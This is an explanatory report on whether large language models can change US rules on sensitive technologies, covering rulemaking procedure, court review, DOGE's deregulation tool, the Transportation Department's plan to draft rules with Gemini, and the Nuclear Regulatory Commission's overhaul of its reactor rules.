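# Whether AI can rewrite government policy on sensitive technologies

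## What it would mean for AI to rewrite policy, and how rules are made

Governments restrict some technologies because misuse or an accident could cause grave harm. These sensitive technologies include nuclear reactors, encryption, synthetic biology, aircraft and pipelines, and governments have recently begun to treat the most capable AI systems, known as frontier models, as sensitive too. The restrictions range from reactor licences to the treaty that bans biological weapons. Officials or legislators agreed to each one under a set procedure, and changing it usually requires a similar procedure.

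Large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained to produce text, such as Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude, are now part of rulemaking. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (Ascher, 2026) gives several American examples. In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), President Trump's cost-cutting office, proposed using an LLM to rescind half of all federal regulations. The Treasury has reported a tool that can identify regulations to repeal and draft the documents. Plans like these have prompted the claim that AI could rewrite government policy, including policy on dangerous technologies.

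### Three readings of the claim

People who say AI can rewrite policy may mean that AI itself decides the policy, that it causes officials to adopt a policy they would not otherwise have adopted, or only that it speeds up a change officials already want.

AI would decide policy in the full sense only if its output took legal effect without any person's consent. In the United States, Congress gives agencies the power to make rules, and officials answer for what the agencies issue. It is easier to imagine a looser version in which an official with the power to sign approves whatever the model produces. Ascher warns of this outcome and of one of its causes, "automation bias", the tendency of people to defer to a machine when its output sounds confident.

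To claim that AI changed officials' minds is to claim that they would have acted differently without it. This is hard to prove because officials usually act for several reasons and rarely record them all.

DOGE's proposal mostly fits the modest reading, in which AI adds speed. The administration wanted fewer regulations before it chose a tool for removing them. Speed can still matter a good deal, because a repeal that takes five years may outlast the government that wanted it. AI can also do more than add speed when officials want fewer rules in general and a tool picks which ones to remove. If Treasury staff adopted a model's repeal list without checking it, the model would have chosen much of the policy's content, even though officials had set its direction.

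AI can influence policy by four routes:

- Drafting official text. The US Transportation Department has reportedly planned to have Google's Gemini write proposed rules.
- Persuading or petitioning. A campaign group could use an LLM to write thousands of differently worded comments on a pipeline rule.
- Producing new findings. An AI system could discover a flaw in an encryption scheme that a standards body was about to approve.
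- Having capabilities that themselves create a danger. A model that can break into computer networks unaided could lead a government to restrict its release.

Only drafting requires the government itself to use AI. In the other routes, officials may never use AI but still face arguments, evidence or a threat that did not exist a year earlier.

### Five instruments, from the easiest to change to the hardest

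AI's ability to rewrite a policy depends partly on the kind of legal text that contains it. Political scientists use the term "veto point" for a stage where a person or body can stop a legal change. In the United States, guidance has the fewest veto points, followed by executive orders, regulations, statutes and treaties.

Agency guidance explains how an agency reads the law or means to enforce it. The agency's leaders can usually issue or withdraw it on their own. For example, the Labor Department took the view in 1999 and 2001 that federal minimum-wage and maximum-hour requirements applied to mortgage-loan officers, reversed itself in 2006, and returned to its original view in 2010, each time without inviting public comment. The Supreme Court held in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Assn* (2015) that the law allowed this. However, guidance lacks the force of law, so an agency can punish someone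 for breaking the underlying statute or regulation but not for disregarding the guidance.

An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies, and it needs only the president's signature. By custom, the White House budget office circulates a draft among the agencies and the Justice Department checks its legality before the president signs, as *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021) describes. Presidents have skipped these steps without legal consequence. But an order must rest on a power that the Constitution or a statute gives the president, it cannot override a statute, and any later president can revoke it. It also usually cannot rewrite a regulation directly. When a president orders an agency to change a safety rule, the order ordinarily only starts the procedure for changing it. The Congressional Research Service's *Can a President Amend Regulations by Executive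 Order?* (2018) describes a partial exception, an order that itself amended the civil service rules under a statute giving the president that power.

A regulation binds the public much as a statute does. An agency must adopt, change or repeal it through a procedure called rulemaking. The White House reviews important rules, Congress can cancel them and courts can set them aside. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Can a New Administration Undo a Previous Administration's Regulations?*, a new administration can stop an unfinished rule immediately but needs a new rulemaking to undo a finished one.

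A statute requires the agreement of both chambers of Congress and the president, or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to overcome a veto. In the Senate, most bills also need 60 of 100 votes to end debate. Pierce (2026), in *The Future of the Duty to Engage in Reasoned Decision-Making*, calls that threshold nearly impossible to reach under present party divisions. Presidents therefore confine most of their legislation to taxing and spending, where a simple majority is enough, and look for ways to act without Congress on everything else.

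A treaty adds foreign governments to the list, because the president's negotiators must first agree on a text with them. As the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026) explains, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee then considers the treaty, two-thirds of the senators present must approve it, and the president completes ratification. If the committee declines to act, the treaty may wait from one Congress to the next. Presidents mostly avoid this process. Treaties account for less than 7 percent of US international agreements since the Second World War era, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part I)*. Leaving a treaty can be much easier than making or amending one. President George W. Bush, for example, took the United States out of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 without a Senate vote.

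### One regulation, from statute to court

Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 208, the rule behind the long American fight over airbags, went through nearly every stage of the rulemaking process. Litigation over it also led to the Supreme Court's decision in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the leading case on how courts judge such rules.

The authority to set car safety standards came from a 1966 statute, in which Congress told the Secretary of Transportation to issue standards that were practicable, met the need for safety and used objective terms. The first version of Standard 208, in 1967, required seatbelts in all cars. Too few people wore them, so in 1969 the department proposed "passive restraints", devices that protect people without any action on their part. Two designs emerged, the airbag and a door-mounted seatbelt that closes around the occupant.

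A proposal of this kind begins the notice-and-comment stage. Under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946, an agency must publish the proposed rule, name its legal authority and let the public respond. The comment period usually lasts 30 to 90 days, according to Harvard EELP's *Regulatory Process Summary* (2025). Courts have added duties that the Act does not spell out. Pierce lists two that bear on any AI-assisted rule. The agency must disclose the data it relies on and answer well-supported criticism. But comments and hearings do not bind the agency. In 1976 one Secretary of Transportation heard the testimony, found passive restraints feasible and suspended the requirement for them anyway, because he expected the public to resist. His successor reinstated it within months, to be phased in over model years 1982 to 1984.

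White House review of agency rules began in 1981, when President Reagan assigned it to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the president's budget office. OIRA now reviews "significant" rules twice, before the agency publishes the proposal and again before it publishes the final version. A rule is significant if it is likely to affect the economy by at least $100 million or if it raises novel legal or policy questions, as rules on new technologies often do. For the costliest rules, the agency must show that the benefits justify the costs. OIRA has 90 days for each review, with a possible 30-day extension, and most often approves rules with changes, according to Ballotpedia's *Completed OIRA review of federal administrative agency rules*. OIRA's *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026) listed a proposal on biotechnology products, which the Agriculture Department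 had submitted on June 8, as pending on July 19, 2026.

Independent agencies, whose leaders have some legal protection from the president, were exempt from this review until an executive order of February 2025. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, must now submit both its rules and its guidance so that OIRA can decide whether they are significant (McGuire 2026). OIRA may therefore be able to block even guidance, the most flexible instrument.

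The agency then publishes the final rule with a statement of its basis and purpose and its answers to the comments. The rule usually cannot take effect for another 30 days. The Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026) also describes the exceptions. An agency can go straight to a final rule when public comment would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". Military and foreign affairs functions are exempt altogether, which is relevant to technologies with military uses.

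Congress can then reject the rule. It had reserved a special right to reject passive restraints, and in 1977 it let the standard stand. Since 1996 the Congressional Review Act has provided a general version of that right. Congress has 60 legislative days to introduce a resolution of disapproval, which can pass the Senate by simple majority and needs the president's signature. If the resolution becomes law, the agency may not issue a "substantially the same" rule unless Congress authorises it. A president is unlikely to sign a resolution against his own agencies' rules, so the Act matters mainly when the White House changes parties. Congress used it once in its first 20 years and a record 22 times in 2025, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Weaponization of the Congressional Review Act in 2025* (2026). Three of those resolutions cancelled California's permission to set stricter vehicle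 emission standards, even though the Senate parliamentarian and Congress's audit office had concluded that the Act did not apply. Richard Revesz, who wrote the article and ran OIRA under President Biden, regards these votes as unlawful. Whether or not they were lawful, the votes showed that the Act's limits depend on whether a majority in Congress chooses to respect them.

Estimates of how long rulemaking takes vary with the rules counted. The Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification?* found a median of 401 days from a rule's first appearance on the government's agenda to final publication, excluding litigation. A Public Citizen study summarised in Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) put the figure at about two and a half years for economically significant rules, and almost four at the Environmental Protection Agency. Both estimates are old. An LLM could shorten the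 time staff spend writing, but not the comment period or the 30-day wait, and OIRA's officials would still have to read the result.

### What judges look for

Standard 208 reached the Supreme Court because the government tried to get rid of it. In 1977 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration expected carmakers to put airbags in 60 percent of new cars and automatic belts in the rest. By 1981 the companies planned to use belts in about 99 percent of new cars, mostly belts that owners could detach and leave off. When the agency, now under President Reagan, concluded that the rule might save few lives for its cost of roughly $1 billion and rescinded it, insurance companies sued.

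The APA tells courts to set aside agency action that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". In State Farm the Supreme Court spelled out what that means. The agency must examine the relevant data and show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". A rule normally fails if the agency

- relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider,
- ignored an important aspect of the problem,
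- gave an explanation that runs counter to its own evidence, or
- reached a conclusion too implausible to pass as a difference of view or a product of expertise.

All nine justices agreed that the agency had failed to address airbags. Requiring them was an obvious answer if detachable belts did not work, and the agency itself still considered them effective, yet the justices found "not one sentence" about that option in its explanation. The industry's lawyers offered reasons in court, but the justices refused to consider them because a court may uphold a rule only on the grounds the agency gave when it acted. The Court also rejected the industry's argument that courts should review the repeal of a rule less strictly than its adoption. The justices split five to four on the detachable belts. Justice Rehnquist, writing for the minority, thought the agency had explained itself well enough, and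 added that a new administration may weigh costs and benefits by its own philosophy. The Court sent the matter back to the agency for reconsideration, without ordering anyone to install airbags.

Arbitrary-and-capricious review thus depends on the agency's written reasons and on the administrative record, the documents and evidence it had before it when it decided. An LLM can produce fluent reasons in any quantity, and one might well have helped the agency notice in 1981 that it had not considered airbags. But LLMs also hallucinate, meaning that they present false statements or invented sources as real, and a reason based on an invented source has no support in the record. Ascher proposes a sensible limit: agencies should not use an LLM where checking its answer takes as much work as doing the task. A government lawyer can check whether a rule fits one court decision, but checking an LLM's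 answer that the rule fits every relevant decision means redoing the research.

Handling public comments is the hard part of using AI in rulemaking. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention already uses generative AI to judge whether commenters support or oppose a proposed rule, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*. If such a tool misses one serious objection among thousands of comments, the agency may never answer it, and a court may strike down the rule as a result. Judges have already ruled against agencies that relied on AI in other kinds of decisions.

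Courts still apply State Farm, though its legal basis can be challenged. Pierce, who wants to keep the doctrine, concedes that the APA's text supports a much weaker test. When Congress passed the APA, the Supreme Court's most recent ruling on the phrase "arbitrary and capricious" was a 1935 case that upheld a rule because a lawyer could imagine a plausible justification for it. The APA also does not apply to the president personally, so an executive order is not subject to this kind of review, although the agency action that carries it out generally is.

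The Supreme Court's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) changed how courts decide whether an agency had the power to make a rule, whereas State Farm concerns whether the agency used its power sensibly. Under the *Chevron* decision of 1984, a court that found a statute ambiguous had to accept any permissible reading by the agency, even if the judges preferred another. In Loper Bright, fishing businesses challenged a rule that made them pay for government observers on their boats. Lower courts had upheld the rule by deferring to the agency. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* by six votes to three and told judges to find the best reading of the statute themselves. They may still learn from the agency's view, particularly on technical matters, and they must still defer on policy choices and findings of fact. Where Congress has plainly left a choice to the agency, the court checks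 only that the agency stayed within its bounds and reasoned properly. Bolinder (2026) argues that courts must now decide whether the agency had authority before they turn to State Farm.

LLMs are good at producing plausible arguments that an old statute covers a new technology, or that it permits an agency to abandon an old safeguard. Before 2024, a plausible argument could be enough if the statute was ambiguous. Now the agency has to persuade a judge that its reading is the best one, which makes this ability less valuable.

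### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The European Commission proposes most EU legislation, which the European Parliament and the Council, made up of national ministers, must normally both approve. The Commission then fills in much of the technical detail through delegated acts, which either the Parliament or the Council can block, and implementing acts, which committees of national officials examine in draft. EU courts can annul acts that exceed the Commission's powers or lack adequate reasons.

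British ministers make most detailed rules as statutory instruments, under powers that an Act of Parliament gives them. Parliament can reject an instrument but can almost never amend it. Britain has no general statute like the APA that requires ministers to consult the public first, though many individual Acts require it. Judges can quash an instrument that is unlawful, irrational or procedurally unfair, but they cannot strike down an Act of Parliament. A British government with a solid majority can change a statute far more easily than an American president can, so the difference in difficulty between changing a regulation and changing a statute is smaller in Britain.

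### Four questions for each case

To judge whether AI changed a particular policy, one has to ask what the AI contributed, who made the decision, whether the change would have happened anyway, and what limited it.

The AI's contribution should be specific, such as a draft, a comment, a proof or a demonstrated ability, and it matters whether anyone checked it. An account of who decided should name the people whose consent the law required at each veto point and note any sign that they merely signed what a model produced.

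Whether the change would have happened anyway is usually the hardest question to settle. If officials announced a goal before the AI system appeared, the system may have affected the speed or the details but is unlikely to have affected the goal. American policy also swings widely without AI. The federal government used to reverse its legal position before the Supreme Court about once every two years, but there were as many as 20 reversals in a three-year period, according to a study that Pierce cites. So an abrupt change soon after a new model's release is weak evidence that the model caused it.

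A statute, a court, a lost vote, or the hours staff have to read a model's output may limit how far AI can rewrite policy. Some of these limits last longer than others. A court that rejects a rule for lack of reasons will probably reject the next one that an agency defends in the same way, but a plan that lapsed because one official lost interest can return under the next official.

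## The US Transportation Department's plan to draft rules with Gemini

The Transportation Department writes the safety rules for aircraft, gas pipelines and trains that carry toxic chemicals. In January 2026 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the department's leaders wanted Google's Gemini to do most of the writing. DOGE had tried something similar across the government the year before, aiming to repeal rules.

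### DOGE's plan to remove half of all regulations

A DOGE presentation dated July 1, 2025 described an "AI Deregulation Decision Tool" that would review about 200,000 federal regulations and identify those that statutes no longer required. DOGE expected to find about 100,000 and wanted them eliminated by January 20, 2026, the first anniversary of President Trump's inauguration, according to a Washington Post report excerpted in Public Citizen's *WaPo*. Agencies had until September 1 to compile their own lists, which DOGE thought would take under four weeks with the tool, according to Engadget's *DOGE is reportedly pushing an AI tool*.

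DOGE had already tried the tool at two agencies. PYMNTS's *DOGE Develops Custom AI Model for Regulatory ‘Delete’ List* reports DOGE's claims that the tool had made decisions on 1,083 sections of regulation at the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) in under two weeks and handled "100% of deregulations" at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. A HUD employee said the tool made several errors, according to TechSpot's *DOGE's AI tool misreads law*.

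FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* draws on documents that the legal group Democracy Forward obtained through freedom-of-information requests. It describes a slide presentation on SweetREX, a tool named after the DOGE associate Christopher Sweet. SweetREX would analyse every HUD regulation and recommend "keep, delete, or partial delete". Lawyers would review the recommendations and agency staff would make the final decision. But under the instructions, elimination was "the default case", and any employee who disagreed was to enter a reason in a spreadsheet. Skerry writes in *Trump’s AI-ification of the Rulemaking Process* that the tool could also draft the proposed and final rules, with human approval at the agency's discretion.

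DOGE told HUD that SweetREX would cut rulemaking time by at least 90 percent. Part of that estimate assumed that staff currently need about 36 hours to review more than 100,000 public comments. If one person did that work, they would spend about 1.3 seconds on each comment. A former Labor Department employee told FedScoop that the review often took weeks, even for rules the department was trying to issue quickly. DOGE evidently did not know how long the existing work took, so its 90 percent estimate is unreliable.

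The official count of repeals is far below DOGE's target. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs' *Regulatory Reform Report* lists 646 deregulatory actions for the fiscal year that ended on September 30, 2025. Only 218 of them changed the Code of Federal Regulations, the compiled text of binding federal rules. The other 428 dealt with guidance, policy letters and internal documents, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Behind the $211.8 Billion* (2026), and most of the 218 removed text that no longer had any effect. The Agriculture Department, for example, counted the removal of tobacco rules whose programmes Congress had ended more than 20 years earlier. The Department of Homeland Security counted the rescission of its anti-terrorism standards for chemical plants, although Congress had let the legal authority for them expire in July 2023.

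The two sets of numbers measure slightly different things. DOGE was probably counting individual sections, and one official action can remove many. The official count also stops nearly four months before DOGE's deadline. Even so, DOGE almost certainly missed its target by a wide margin, because the 218 actions would have had to remove about 460 sections each to reach 100,000. The administration's 2026 regulatory plan lists 702 further deregulatory actions, up from 482 in the 2025 plan, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin maps out sweeping rollback of regulations*, but these are only planned.

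The AI's contribution to the repeals that did happen is harder to determine. The official list does not record whether an agency used AI. HUD's inventory of AI uses omits SweetREX, and one of FedScoop's sources, who knew the documents, could not tell whether HUD had rescinded any rule on SweetREX's recommendation. Trump had also set the goal of cutting regulations months before DOGE's presentation, when he ordered agencies early in his second term to remove ten regulations for every new one.

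### The Gemini demonstration

ProPublica based its account of the Transportation Department's plan on department records and interviews with six employees. In December 2025, more than 100 staff attended a demonstration, including division heads, senior lawyers and civil servants from the offices that write rules. The presenter said Gemini could handle 80 to 90 percent of the work of writing regulations and staff could do the rest. He asked the audience for a topic and typed its keywords into Gemini, which produced something that looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking, the document an agency publishes to invite comments. One employee recalled that it seemed to lack the text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations.

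That would be a large omission, because only the regulatory text is binding. It might state, for example, how often a pipeline operator must inspect a weld. Most of a typical notice is preamble, in which the agency explains the problem, the evidence and its reasons. According to one employee, the audience saw Gemini produce text that resembled a preamble but no actual rule. One person's memory of one demonstration can't show what Gemini would do with a fuller prompt.

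The presenter reportedly dismissed most of what goes into these preambles as "word salad". Some of it is routine, but courts look in the preamble for the agency's reasons, as the airbag case showed.

At a meeting in January 2026, the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, set a target of 30 days to get from an idea to a complete draft ready for OIRA. He thought this was possible because he expected Gemini to produce a draft in no more than 20 minutes. According to the meeting notes, he said that the department did not need a perfect rule or even a very good one. "We want good enough," he said, and "We're flooding the zone." He called the department the first agency "fully enabled to use AI to draft rules". Two senior technology officials in the administration doubted that the department was leading the way, and one of them attributed the claim to marketing. But according to an employee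 who had heard about it in a briefing, the department had already used AI to draft a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rule, which was still unpublished.

### Speed, expertise and checking

The officials mainly argue that complex rules take months or years to write. That delay holds up new safety requirements as well as repeals, so an administration with different aims might also want faster drafting. The department is also under pressure because its workforce of 57,000 has shrunk by nearly 4,000 since Trump returned to office, including more than 100 lawyers, according to ProPublica. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, which is highly sceptical of the Gemini plan, accepts that the next administration may have even more work and fewer people to do it, and that current LLMs could help review legal literature or identify objections to a proposal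 before the public raises them.

Employees who objected told ProPublica that rule writers need to know the engineering, statutes and case law, and that some colleagues had done the work for decades. Mistakes could lead to lawsuits, injuries or deaths. To these employees, the presenter seemed to have little concern about hallucinations because staff would catch them. One employee took this to mean their jobs would be "to proofread this machine product". Mike Horton, the department's acting chief AI officer until August 2025, compared the plan to having a high school intern write the rules.

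Agencies have always given drafting to junior people and checked the result, so Horton's comparison to an intern is less damning than it sounds. But an intern cannot produce a draft every 20 minutes. If leaders want a large volume of rules, the remaining experts have to review all the drafts, and Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America pointed out to ProPublica that many of the department's experts have left. Their departure makes Gemini more attractive to the department but also makes its output harder to check.

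Skerry (2026), in *Don't Believe the Hype*, argues that checking the model's work would probably take longer than having experts assemble the evidence themselves, because a reviewer would have to confirm every item the model used and then look for whatever it had missed. Skerry writes for Public Citizen, an advocacy group that opposes any use of AI in rulemaking, and offers no timings to support the claim. It is plausible for a rule that rests on hundreds of technical studies, but much less so for the removal of a cross-reference to a repealed statute, which a lawyer can check in minutes. The staff's worry about errors was also about Gemini as it was in late 2025, and a more accurate model would give them less reason to worry.

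### What has happened since

It is not publicly known whether the department has published any rule that Gemini drafted. ProPublica did not identify the aviation rule, and readers of the Federal Register, where agencies publish their rules, generally cannot tell from a rule's text how staff produced it. The department's public inventory of AI uses, now called the *DOT Consolidated Super Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026), is of limited help. Its catalogue entry lists the period covered as October 1 to November 15, 2025, before the demonstration, although the department updated the file in October 2026.

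An AI policy from the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) requires a "qualified and responsible employee" to review and validate the results when staff use AI for a "final DOT action document". The policy's header is dated August 26, but its effective date is still given as "July XX". The policy does not define "final DOT action document", so it is unclear whether a proposed rule counts. It also sets no standard for the review, so an employee who skims a draft for typing errors might claim to have reviewed it. The department's offices can request waivers from the policy for a "compelling business reason".

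The policy also requires the department to destroy prompts and outputs after seven days. Staff must first move anything that qualifies as an official record into a filing system, so some of this material should survive. The rest will be gone long before a typical comment period closes. LLMs tend to give the answer a prompt invites, so *Some First Principles* recommends that reviewers see the prompts behind an output. If an official had asked Gemini to justify a decision already made, the prompt might be the only evidence of this. Newhouse (2026), in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, reports mounting concern that AI will make agency decisions harder to explain and defend.

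Other agencies are using more AI, though seldom to write rules. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) says 56 agencies reported 3,611 uses of all kinds for 2025, slightly more than double the year before. The agencies that use or test AI in rulemaking do so mainly to handle public comments, the Society of Environmental Journalists notes. The Treasury is an exception because it reportedly has a repeal tool. Its inventory of AI uses grew from 54 to 129 in a year. FedScoop's *IRS ramps up AI use amid staff cuts, Treasury inventory shows* connects the growth to thousands of job cuts at the IRS, which the Treasury Secretary had said an "AI boom" would help offset.

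The Treasury's record of repeals suggests that such a tool might work well for finding obsolete guidance. The department reported 118 deregulatory actions in fiscal 2025, and the GW Regulatory Studies Center found that none was a rulemaking. They were mainly notices declaring old tax guidance obsolete, some of it about provisions that Congress had repealed years or decades before. An LLM can search a large archive for references to repealed law, and a tax lawyer can quickly check each one it finds. It is unknown whether the Treasury used its tool for this, and the repeals probably saved taxpayers little, since few people can have been spending money to comply with guidance on a repealed tax.

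### How much time faster drafting would save

A rough calculation shows how far the 30-day target could shorten a major rule. The Public Citizen study cited earlier found that economically significant rules take about two and a half years, or 913 days, from first appearance on the government's agenda to final publication. No published figures divide that time into stages, so the calculation needs several assumptions:

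- OIRA uses its full 90 days for each of its two reviews, without an extension.
- The comment period lasts 60 days.
- The department spends a year getting from the idea to a draft ready for OIRA, of which 245 days go on analysis and 120 on writing.
- The remaining 308 days go on answering comments and preparing the final rule, and AI does not shorten them.
- Someone sues on the day of publication, and the court takes a year to decide.

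The table compares the usual process with two versions of the plan. In the cautious version, Gemini cuts the writing from 120 days to 30, and the analysis takes as long as before. In the ambitious version, the department fully meets Zerzan's target, and analysis and writing together take 30 days.

| Stage (days) | Usual process | Only writing is faster | Zerzan's target met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis before the proposal | 245 | 245 | 30, including writing |
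| Writing the proposal | 120 | 30 | included above |
| OIRA review of the proposal | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Public comment | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Answering comments, preparing the final rule | 308 | 308 | 308 |
| OIRA review of the final rule | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| **Total to publication** | **913** | **823** | **578** |
| Lawsuit | 365 | 365 | 365 |
| **Total including the lawsuit** | **1,278** | **1,188** | **943** |

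Faster writing alone saves 90 days, about 10 percent of the time to publication. If writing took up half of the first year instead of a third, it would save 153 days, or 17 percent. Meeting Zerzan's target saves 335 days, or 37 percent, but nearly three-quarters of that comes from compressing the analysis. For an aviation rule, the analysis might include crash data, engineering tests and estimates of cost to airlines, none of which a 20-minute draft supplies. Even if the department meets the target, publication still takes 578 days, 548 of them after the draft has gone to OIRA.

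The department could also lose the time it saved if a judge strikes the rule down. Repeating everything from the 30-day draft to publication would take 578 days. If Gemini had saved only the 90 days of writing, a 16-percentage-point increase in the chance of losing would be enough to make the department finish later on average. If it had saved 335 days, the increase would have to be 58 points. Zerzan's preference for "good enough" is therefore easier to defend if Gemini can compress the analysis, at least for an official who cares only about time. But courts are most likely to fault compressed analysis, and a calculation in days leaves out the harm that a badly made safety rule could do while the case is pending.

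Some of the remaining stages could take less time than the table shows. OIRA answers to the president and can finish well within 90 days when he wants a rule. AI might also shorten the work of answering comments. If it halved those 308 days and the department also met Zerzan's target, the total would fall to 424 days. An administration in a hurry could probably reduce it further by choosing the shortest defensible comment period.

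Delays caused by opposition are harder to shorten than drafting time. Skerry argues that agencies' largest problem is corporate and political resistance to finishing rules, and the GW Regulatory Studies Center describes a similar obstacle to repealing them. Established firms may quietly defend regulations they have already paid to comply with, because the cost keeps new competitors out. These firms will still lobby and sue to keep the old rule, even though Gemini can write a repeal notice in 20 minutes.

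### Who chooses what a rule contains

In the December demonstration, Gemini generated the sample notice from only a topic suggested by an audience member. Officials writing a real rule on pipeline inspections have to decide which pipelines it covers, how often operators must inspect them, and how much cost is acceptable for how much safety. If an official enters only the topic, the draft will either leave those choices blank, as the sample notice seems to have done, or contain choices that no official made.

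Ascher (2026), in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, concludes from ProPublica's report that the department means to let LLMs make the decisions. That goes somewhat beyond the evidence. Zerzan spoke of drafts, the presenter left 10 to 20 percent of the work to staff, and an official still has to approve each rule. But a first draft influences the final rule even when people are free to change it. An official with 30 days and several drafts to read will mostly edit the existing text, and may never consider an option that the draft leaves out. In *Some First Principles*, the administrative law scholar Bridget Dooling also warns, "If you skip the writing, it's easy to skip the thinking." Rule writers often discover that a requirement is unworkable when they try to write it down.

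Arbitrary-and-capricious review may not catch this, because a court examines the reasons the agency published. Once an official signs a preamble, the reasons in it become the agency's, even if Gemini came up with them first. Ascher sees reasonable but untested arguments that an agency breaks the law if it merely proofreads an LLM's output, because the agency itself must weigh the evidence and consider the comments. To win on that ground, a challenger would probably have to show how staff produced the draft, and the department may have destroyed the prompts by then.

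DOGE's instructions to HUD staff show another way the choice can shift. The stated aim was to eliminate provisions "that may represent potential overreach" or impose unnecessary burdens beyond what Congress had legislated. Almost any regulation might fit that description, and an LLM prompted to find overreach will tend to find it. HUD's experts could still object, but only line by line and with reasons, while a deletion that nobody had time to examine would stay on the list. The people who write the prompt and set the default therefore decide most of what gets cut, and they decide more of it as the agency loses staff.

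## The rewriting of US nuclear reactor rules

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is rewriting most of its regulations under an order that President Trump signed in May 2025. AI has played three parts in this overhaul. The large electricity needs of AI data centres give politicians a reason to want new reactors quickly. Government laboratories and technology companies are testing AI tools that draft the safety documents required for a licence application. NRC staff also use AI in their licensing work. There is no public evidence that AI has written any of the rules.

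### What the Atomic Energy Act allows

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires anyone running a commercial reactor to have a licence from the NRC. The Department of Energy (DOE) and the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War (DOW), can authorise reactors for their own limited purposes. A company still needs the NRC's approval to deploy the same design commercially, as the law firm Orrick's *Proposed NRC Rule Leverages DOE and DOW Authorizations for More Efficient Licensing* (2026) explains.

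Under the Act, the NRC can make, amend and rescind rules, and it can decide what information an application must contain. But before it grants a licence, it must find that the plant will provide "adequate protection" for public health and safety, a phrase Congress did not define. In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1987), a federal appeals court held that the NRC may not consider cost when it decides how much safety adequate protection requires, but may do so when it decides whether to demand more than that.

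The NRC can therefore relax a rule if it concludes the rule demands more than adequate protection and costs too much, or if it concludes from new evidence that a less strict rule would still protect people adequately. In both cases its reasons must survive arbitrary-and-capricious review. Because "adequate protection" is so open-ended, judges will probably treat its meaning as a choice Congress left to the NRC, even after Loper Bright, and focus on the agency's reasons.

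The NRC must make the finding before it licenses a reactor, and it cannot let another department make it. It also cannot abolish the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of independent experts, because the Act created the committee. Only Congress can remove these limits, and it still passes nuclear legislation. A larger 2026 law included four nuclear bills, according to *Summary of the Nuclear Bills in the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs* by the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a think tank that supports advanced reactors.

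### Executive Order 14300 and the laws before it

Executive Order 14300 directed the NRC to carry out a "wholesale revision" of its regulations and guidance. The agency had nine months to propose the new rules and 18 months, until November 23, 2026, to finish them, according to NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*. The order also set a separate 18-month limit on decisions about new reactors. It also told the NRC to reconsider how it regulates low doses of radiation, speed up approval of designs that DOE or the military had already tested, and reduce the advisory committee's work to the legal minimum.

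A company cannot sue the NRC for missing the order's deadline, but the president can pressure it in other ways. Within a month of signing the order, Trump dismissed one of the five commissioners, Christopher Hanson. The NRC must also submit its rules to the White House for review. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, said in September 2026 that Trump's nuclear orders had "compromised the political independence and oversight authority" of the NRC. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, rejected this in an interview with Reuters (Murphy, 2026, *US nuclear regulator’s overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*). He said the NRC follows the administration's general policies, as every executive agency does, but still makes its own regulatory decisions.

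Congress had been pushing in the same direction for years. A 2019 law required the NRC to write licensing rules for any type of reactor, because the existing rules assumed a reactor cooled by ordinary water and developers of other designs had to request exemptions. The NRC finished the new rules, known as Part 53, in March 2026, almost two years before the legal deadline. The ADVANCE Act of 2024, which passed the Senate 88 to 2, cut fees for advanced reactor applicants, ordered a faster process for very small reactors and told the NRC to add efficiency to its mission statement.

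A rule based on a statute is safer from the next president than one based only on an executive order. The NRC's *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026), a final rule from April, cites both the ADVANCE Act and the order. If a later president revoked the order, the NRC could still defend the rule as carrying out the Act.

### The proposals of 2026

The largest proposal covers almost every stage of a nuclear plant's life, from design approval to decommissioning. It runs to 553 pages, according to Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. The NRC (2026) announced it on July 1 as its most comprehensive update of reactor licensing in decades, and Nieh said it would remove "rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism". The main changes are these:

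- A developer could begin some work on a site once the NRC had accepted its application for review. NRC oversight of construction would concentrate on the systems that matter most for safety.
- Emergency planning zones could vary with the design of the reactor, so a small plant might need a much smaller zone than a large one.
- Licence renewals would last longer, and the criteria for choosing sites would suit a wider range of technologies.
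- Operators could use a different quality assurance standard and more highly enriched fuel.

The public had 45 days to comment, so anyone who wanted to read the whole proposal in that time had to read about 12 pages a day. At the end of July, at least six NRC proposals were open for comment at once, on subjects that included nuclear waste, environmental reviews and radiation.

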